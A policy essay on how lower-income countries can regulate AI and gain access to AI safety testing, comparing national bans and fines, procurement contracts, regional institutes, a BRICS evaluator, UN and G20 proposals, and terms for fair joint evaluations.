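| Country | Tool | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| India, 2024 | Prior permission | The government told platforms to get permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models. It dropped the requirement two weeks later. |
| India, 2025 | Rules for officials | The finance ministry told staff not to use tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices. |
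| Nigeria, 2024–2025 | Competition and consumer law | A regulator fined Meta $220 million over WhatsApp's handling of personal data, and a tribunal upheld the fine. |
| Kenya, 2023–2025 | Suspension and data protection law | The government suspended Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises in return for cryptocurrency. The High Court later ordered it to delete the data. |
| Philippines, 2026 | Temporary block | The government blocked the chatbot Grok over sexualised images of real people, then restored access after the developer promised changes. |

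None of these governments needed an AI laboratory to act. The Kenyan court could ask whether the company had carried out a proper data protection assessment, and anyone could see what was wrong with Grok's pictures. The Worldcoin and WhatsApp cases concerned personal data rather than the safety of an AI model. Governments without their own testers would find it much harder to respond to a dangerous ability that shows up only in careful tests.

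India's retreat from requiring prior permission suggests that such a rule is difficult even for a country of 1.4 billion people. Its advisory gave no method for deciding which models were unreliable. A government that requires approval but can't assess the applications will either delay or approve all of them.

The size of a country's market also affects how a company responds. While fighting penalties in Nigeria, which has more than 200 million people, Meta said in court papers that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram there, though it later settled with the data protection regulator. If a developer makes $500,000 a year from a small country, it may agree to a $50,000 local test but would rather leave than spend $2 million changing its model. Leaving could hurt the country's clinics and small businesses more than it hurts the developer.

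Fines in smaller countries can be too low to matter. Kenya's Data Protection Act, as passed in 2019, caps them at 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower. For a company with annual sales of $10 billion, the cap is about $38,000 at 130 shillings to the dollar, while the maximum under the EU's AI Act would be $300 million. The order to delete the iris scans was a more serious threat to Worldcoin than any fine Kenya could impose.

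Neither Kenya nor Nigeria owned the AI infrastructure, but both had courts or regulators willing to use ordinary law. Their cases show that the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA) is too pessimistic about such efforts. Its *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026) argues that countries can pass AI and data laws yet have little real control, because authority follows ownership of the infrastructure. SAIIA's own example points to a different weakness, a lack of careful checking that more computing power would not have fixed. South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 after at least six of its 67 academic references proved to be fabricated.

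A ban is the strongest tool a small country has, but it does little to reduce the risks from a model. If the Philippines blocks a model, a criminal abroad can still use it to attack a bank in Manila, while the bank's own security staff lose a tool that might have helped them. Blocking a website also does not affect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Governments can also abuse the power to block services. Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months from June 2021, after the company deleted a post by the president, and a West African regional court later ruled the ban unlawful.

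Governments have more control over deployment risks, because a local organisation usually runs the system. A company in Nairobi that builds a medical chatbot on an American model needs Kenyan customers and perhaps a Kenyan licence. The health regulator can suspend that company even if the American developer never responds to the regulator. Banking and telecoms regulators have similar power over the firms they license.

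A ministry that buys the chatbot could also use its contract to require a test in the patients' languages before the final payment, prompt reports of dangerous answers, and notice whenever the underlying model changes. The supplier may not be able to promise notice, because the developer may not tell the supplier about changes. In that case, the ministry could put the same 200 questions to the chatbot every month. If the rate of dangerous answers rose from 2% to 10%, the ministry would expect to see about 20 of them instead of four. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price, and with answers of the length assumed earlier, each check would cost about $9 in model fees and take about ten hours of a health worker's time.

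## Which arrangements could close the gap or work around it?

A health ministry can put 200 questions to a chatbot every month, but it can't find out alone whether a new model is able to attack computer networks. For that it needs an institute of its own, a share in somebody else's, or a right to see the results. Several arrangements of these kinds exist or are under discussion:

| Arrangement | What it would test | Who would control it | Cost | Status in late 2026 | Strongest objection |
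|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An institute in every country | Whatever each government chooses | Each government | $10 million a year each, on the American centre's budget | Rare in lower-income countries | Too few experienced testers |
| An African institute | Risks in Africa, including in local languages | Probably the African Union | About $182,000 per country, on the same budget | A researchers' proposal | Governments may ignore its results |
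| A Southeast Asian network | Probably local languages and uses | The region's governments | Low, if members share existing tools | In planning since 2025 | Singapore has most of the expertise |
| Eswatini's standards centre | AI systems in African conditions | The standards authority and a partner | Not announced | Open, but without its laboratory | Too many roles and perhaps too few customers |
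| A BRICS mechanism | AI in general | BRICS governments | Not announced | A South African proposal | Members with AI companies to protect |
| UN capacity-building | Little or nothing directly | UN bodies and donors | Varies by programme | Mostly training and discussion | Skills without access to models |
| A Global South research network | Languages, health tools and social effects | Research groups | Varies by project | Active since February 2026 | No power over developers |

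### An institute in every country

A national institute could investigate whatever its government needed to know, without waiting for a neighbour to take an interest. The total cost would be high. In 2023 the World Bank classed 80 members of WHO as lower-income. If each had the American centre's budget, they would together spend

80 × $10 million = $800 million a year.

That is more than funders are estimated to spend on all AI in development. Salaries are lower in Dhaka than in Washington, but model fees are the same. Money also wouldn't solve the shortage of experienced evaluators. Ten per institute would mean 800 in all, nearly eight times the technical staff of Britain's AISI. Many would repeat tests of dangerous abilities whose results apply everywhere.

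A small unit is much easier to justify. Six people at $25,000 a year, plus $100,000 for model fees and paid reviewers, would cost $250,000. Eighty such units would cost $20 million a year, one-fortieth of the first total. Before a country can rely on anyone else's tests, it needs people who can read foreign assessments, run tests in local languages and follow up reports of harm. These units could do that work, though they couldn't test whether frontier models help people make biological weapons.

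In a session transcribed in dig.watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research group Digital Futures Lab, warned that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to get their own AI safety institutes soon.

### Pooling within a region

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an African AI Safety Institute, an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security. In its review of national strategies, only 26.8% of the countries measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

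They wrote that no African country hosted a dedicated institute, although Kenya had joined the international network the year before. Both can be true if Kenya joined before it had built much of an institute. Adan and Wiaterek, whose paper examines who controls AI evaluations, are also among the proposal's 25 authors, so the two papers aren't independent support for the same idea.

Split equally among the African Union's 55 members, a $10 million budget would cost each about $182,000 a year. The language tests would need only a small part of it. Suppose the institute put the 699 prompts from the network's English test to Claude Fable 5.2 in 25 languages. With the same answer lengths, scoring time and $5 wage as in the health ministry's test, one round would cost

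model fees: 25 × 699 × $0.044 = $769

scoring: 25 × 699 × 3 minutes = 874 hours, or about $4,370.

Translating the prompts at ten minutes each would add a one-time cost of about $14,600. Testing twenty models a year would then cost roughly $103,000 in fees and scoring, which leaves most of the budget for permanent staff. Covering 25 languages would leave out nearly all of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages, though a well-chosen 25 would reach a much larger share of speakers than of languages.

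Southeast Asia's regional association, ASEAN, began planning an AI safety network in 2025 under Malaysia's chairmanship. One member, Singapore, already has an institute and testing software, and has led all three joint exercises. Cambodia or Laos could therefore start using good tools quickly. But if Singapore ran every test and wrote every scoring guide, the region would repeat the arrangement in which Kenya wrote tasks for others to run. An African institute would have no dominant member at first, so it would take longer to set up but might be easier to share.

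### When shared services have worked

Southern Africa's shared accreditation body is the most encouraging precedent. If each of its 14 countries had only 17 laboratories and certifiers to accredit, none could support a body alone, but together they would have

14 × 17 = 238,

which is within the World Bank's break-even range.

A laboratory that passes can also use its accreditation straight away, without waiting for its own government to repeat the assessment, so it gets something for its fee.

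Joint medicine reviews in East Africa have been less successful. The shared scientific work got much faster, but companies still waited months for each country to act on it. The African Medicines Agency may have the same problem, since its opinions don't bind its members.

An African AI institute's work could easily stall once it has test results. For example, it might find that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Hausa. If no health ministry has a rule for responding to such a finding, officials in Nigeria and Niger may each order a new review or do nothing. The institute's members could agree beforehand not to buy any chatbot that fails the regional test until the supplier fixes it. Each member could still add its own checks, but would have to explain why.

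Countries can also share a laboratory without owning it jointly. The Gambia had samples of the contaminated syrups tested in Ghana without a new regional body, but only after children had died. A standing contract would have made the same help available sooner. For AI testing, Zambia could pay an institute elsewhere to run a model while Zambian health workers wrote the questions and scored the answers. Such a contract could start within months and would show whether there was enough work to justify a permanent regional body.

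### Eswatini's standards centre

On 27 October 2026, the Eswatini Standards Authority and AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026), the authority will provide leadership and knowledge of standards, and AICE Africa will provide AI expertise and do technical work. The partners want Africa to depend less on outsiders to evaluate the AI it uses.

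The laboratory is still a proposal. It would compare AI systems with international standards while taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure. The centre will first reorganise the authority's own work, including an AI platform called EswasaOne that brings together standards, certification and inspection. Training for auditors and regulators will come later. The partners will also explore certification, but say it depends on validated test methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

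That is a sensible order, and a standards authority has some advantages over a new institute because it already employs inspectors and deals with companies. Southern Africa's shared accreditation body also serves Eswatini, so a future laboratory could apply there for accreditation.

The centre plans to draw on two international standards, ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risk. Using only these, it could certify a hospital's procedures without measuring how often the hospital's chatbot is wrong. It needs the laboratory to measure that. Eswatini has just over a million people, so the centre would probably have to sell its services across the region to find enough customers for the laboratory.

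It could also face a conflict of interest common in small standards bodies, because the same partnership plans to introduce AI, train those who assess it and perhaps certify it. If AICE Africa helped build a system, somebody else should test it. EswasaOne would be a good first case. An outside team could check whether it gives companies correct information about standards, and the authority could publish the results before offering to assess anyone else's AI.

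The partners plan a regional summit in Mbabane in July 2027. Signed contracts for testing would be better evidence of progress than the number of delegates who attend.

### A BRICS evaluator

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in New Delhi in September 2026. At the meeting, President Cyril Ramaphosa said South Africa had proposed that the group establish "an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of artificial intelligence" (SAnews, *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He also called for mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that grow stronger as AI becomes more capable, and investment in developing countries' own AI.

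Ramaphosa did not name a host or give a budget or timetable. The leaders had adopted their joint declaration the day before, according to SAnews' *BRICS to strengthen cooperation in ICTs* (2026). The passages on AI summarised in webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) deal mainly with access to AI, trustworthy technology and uses in fields such as energy and health. They support reducing risks in general terms but include no plan for a joint tester.

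A BRICS mechanism would be attractive because China, India and South Africa are all outside the international network, and Chinese developers make the best open-weight models. Evaluators could download and test those models without permission. They could also pay to test American models already on sale. Unreleased models would be much harder to access, especially those from American companies.

Ramaphosa compared AI with aviation, medicines, nuclear power and finance, where outside oversight is normal. But inspectors in those industries have legal powers. A BRICS evaluator would have none unless its members passed laws or made its tests a condition of government contracts.

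Its independence would also be in doubt, because some members have AI companies to promote. *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks* (Patel, 2026) reports that the South African president supported a Chinese AI plan at the same summit. China will host the next summit in 2027, according to *BRICS Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (SAnews, 2026). If China funded and housed the evaluator, readers would reasonably wonder whether it would publish bad results about a Chinese model. They could ask the same about American and British evaluators and their own countries' companies.

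The members could reduce this doubt by having teams in two countries run each test separately and promising in advance to publish both results. Outsiders could then also repeat the tests on open-weight models. Without a rule like this, the testing might be independent only of the United States.

### The UN and the Manchester Compact

The UN includes almost every lower-income country, more than any of the other bodies. In July 2024 its General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, that encouraged cooperation in building AI capacity. But the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue don't test AI.

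A stronger UN role might resemble WHO's prequalification of medicines, with one body assessing AI models and sharing its findings in confidence. That body would need skilled testers and an agreement with developers, and the UN's most powerful members could object to findings about their own companies. Training officials is much easier to agree on. Officials who can read an evaluation critically can use results from anywhere, but they still can't test a model that the developer won't share.

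Britain has proposed another route through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents the principle behind it, that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would include independent safety checks, incident reports and a way for people to intervene, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026).

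The plan includes independent checks, but that doesn't guarantee that poorer countries could take part in them or see the results. Britain's AISI could test a model independently of its developer and still keep the findings from a ministry in Lusaka. To help that ministry, the final text would have to give it access to the findings or let it nominate testers. India is the only lower-income country with its own seat in the G20. The African Union also has a seat and could ask for both provisions.

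The compact may not get that far. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reports that President Trump rejects the global rules Britain wants. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on a Politico article, cites China's ambitions and a tight timetable as further obstacles. An agreement without the United States could still cover sharing among its signatories, but it would leave out the government with the most influence over leading developers.

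### The Global South research network

Research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at a summit in India on 20 February 2026. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab, ITS Rio in Brazil and a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The groups can work together without waiting for governments to negotiate a treaty or create an institute.

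The five projects the network announced for its first year cover multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms for incident reports, guidance for government buyers, methods for studying effects on jobs, and evaluations of health information tools. The guidance for buyers could matter most, because it might give the other projects paying users. For example, a benchmark in Telugu has little effect until a ministry asks suppliers for their scores on it.

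Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what such work could catch. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI model may miss a medical emergency. Testers would need to know the phrase to think of including it in a test.

The network has no power to make a developer fix what it finds. As Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant told the launch session, "there is no penalty of not being safe". Major AI companies promised at the same summit to share data on how people use their models and to develop multilingual benchmarks, but those commitments are voluntary. Microsoft also offered infrastructure support, which would help a small research group but could make it dependent on a company whose products it may need to test.

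Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, noted that several networks were starting at once, including others in Africa and China and at the UN, and he wanted them to coordinate instead of competing. These efforts already overlap. Seven people from the Global Center on AI Governance, another founder of the new network, co-wrote the proposal for an African institute. If the same few experts have to attend every network's meetings, adding networks could leave them less time for testing. The networks could save effort by agreeing on one format for incident reports and one public list of the languages each group is testing.

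### Conditions for a fair joint test

Joint testing already exists, so improving its terms may be quicker than creating a new body. Adan and colleagues turn their framework into five conditions and apply them to Kenya's part in the July 2025 test of AI agents:

| What each participant should have | What Kenya had |
|---|---|
| Leadership of at least one kind of harm or task, including how to score it | Partly met. Kenya wrote new tasks but led no strand and didn't set the scoring. |
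| Direct access to models and computing power | Not met. Singapore ran the tests on its own platform. |
| Written access terms that last several years | No public record of such terms |
| Tasks that reflect local risks, and automated judges checked in each language | Partly met. The tasks covered regional risks, but the judges were unreliable in Kiswahili. |
| Freedom to publish separately and to keep using the tests | Partly met. Kenyan staff were named as authors, with no documented right to reuse the material. |

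Outsiders can check most of these conditions against published documents, so the conditions are more useful than a promise of "inclusion". They also separate problems that need different solutions. For example, more computing power would help meet the second condition but not the first.

Direct model access would probably be the cheapest improvement. Kenya contributed ten tasks, and running each one five times would cost $1,327 per model at $26.54 per attempt, the average cost of a task in Artificial Analysis' demanding tests. Kenya's tasks would probably cost far less because they used simulated tools. Setting up the software and training staff to run it would take more effort than paying for the tests.

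Letting every participant lead a strand is harder. The July exercise had 156 tasks in each language, divided between fraud and leaks of sensitive information. If nine participants each led a strand of 78 tasks, there would be

9 × 78 = 702 tasks in each language,

or 4.5 times as many for people to translate and review. Members could take turns instead. With three strands in each exercise, all ten could lead one within four exercises. But Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025, and a place in a rotation is worth little if the exercises have stopped.

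Local control can also make results harder to compare. If Kenya and Canada score fraud differently, a higher pass rate in Canada may only reflect a more lenient scoring rule. A joint test could have a common core that everyone scores the same way, and each leader could design an additional strand. When members disagree about an answer in the core, they could publish the scores under both rules.

Whether participants get a written agreement for several years of access depends mainly on developers, who usually offer support for one project at a time. An open-weight model avoids this problem because a participant can keep its own copy. For closed models, the lead institutes could request access on behalf of all participants, but a developer that trusts Britain's security arrangements may not trust those of a new institute.

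The right to publish and reuse also needs limits. A country that released secret questions would spoil them for everyone, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals. A delay or a rule against publishing particular details would deal with both problems. Letting the lead institute veto the conclusions, however, would defeat the purpose of the right.

Adan and colleagues derived these five conditions from exercises that fell short, so there is no example yet of a joint test that met all five and produced better evidence. Some participants might also prefer a smaller role. For example, a member with two staff may have good reasons to check translations this year and let someone else lead.

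### Should countries specialise?

In one possible division of labour, a few well-equipped institutes would test dangerous abilities while others tested languages and everyday use. Suppose Britain needs 10 weeks to test a model's hacking ability and 8 weeks to test its safety in Kiswahili, because it first has to find suitable speakers. Kenya, starting with little experience of hacking tests, needs 40 weeks and 4 weeks. If both countries do both tests, they spend

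(10 + 8) + (40 + 4) = 62 weeks.

If Britain does the first test, Kenya does the second and they share everything, they spend only 14. Kenya gets a better hacking test than it could have run, and Britain learns about weaknesses that criminals could exploit from anywhere. Fewer laboratories also need to hold dangerous information.

Kenya may take 40 weeks to run a hacking test only because it lacks practice. If each test took 30% less time than the one before, its first five would take 40, 28, 20, 14 and 10 weeks, and the fifth would be as fast as Britain's. But Kenya will never run the first test if the two countries always divide the work by who is faster today. The five tests would take Kenya about 111 weeks in total, compared with 50 in Britain, so it would make no sense for 80 countries to do this, though it might for three or four.

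Specialisation also saves time only if the specialists share their results. The American centre has stopped publishing its evaluations, and Britain's cybersecurity agency wouldn't name the weak encryption methods it knew about. A country that gave up testing dangerous abilities in exchange for access to such findings could end up with neither the findings nor tests of its own.

Adan and colleagues object more generally to arrangements in which some countries contribute language work while others control the models and scoring. They concede that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have specialised by agreement. A voluntary division could be fair, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a division is voluntary when one side has all the computers.

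WHO's polio network divides work in a similar way among more than 140 laboratories in about 90 countries. Many look for the virus in patients' samples, while a smaller number identify the strain or read its genes. WHO regularly checks the laboratories' competence, and they can take on more advanced work as they improve. The system has been very useful, but sending samples elsewhere takes time. When researchers in Kinshasa tried a faster genetic method on site in 2021 and 2022, they got results about three weeks sooner on average, partly because the samples didn't have to travel.

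Specialisation in AI testing would be much easier to defend if it adopted two features of that network. Every laboratory does real tests and has to show that it can do them well, and its present role doesn't settle its future one. A language institute could run its own models, set its own scoring rules and send two people a year to work with a team that tests dangerous abilities. Tests involving biological weapons would probably stay closed to these visitors, but hacking tests on open-weight models could be open to them, since anyone can already download such a model and practise on an isolated network.
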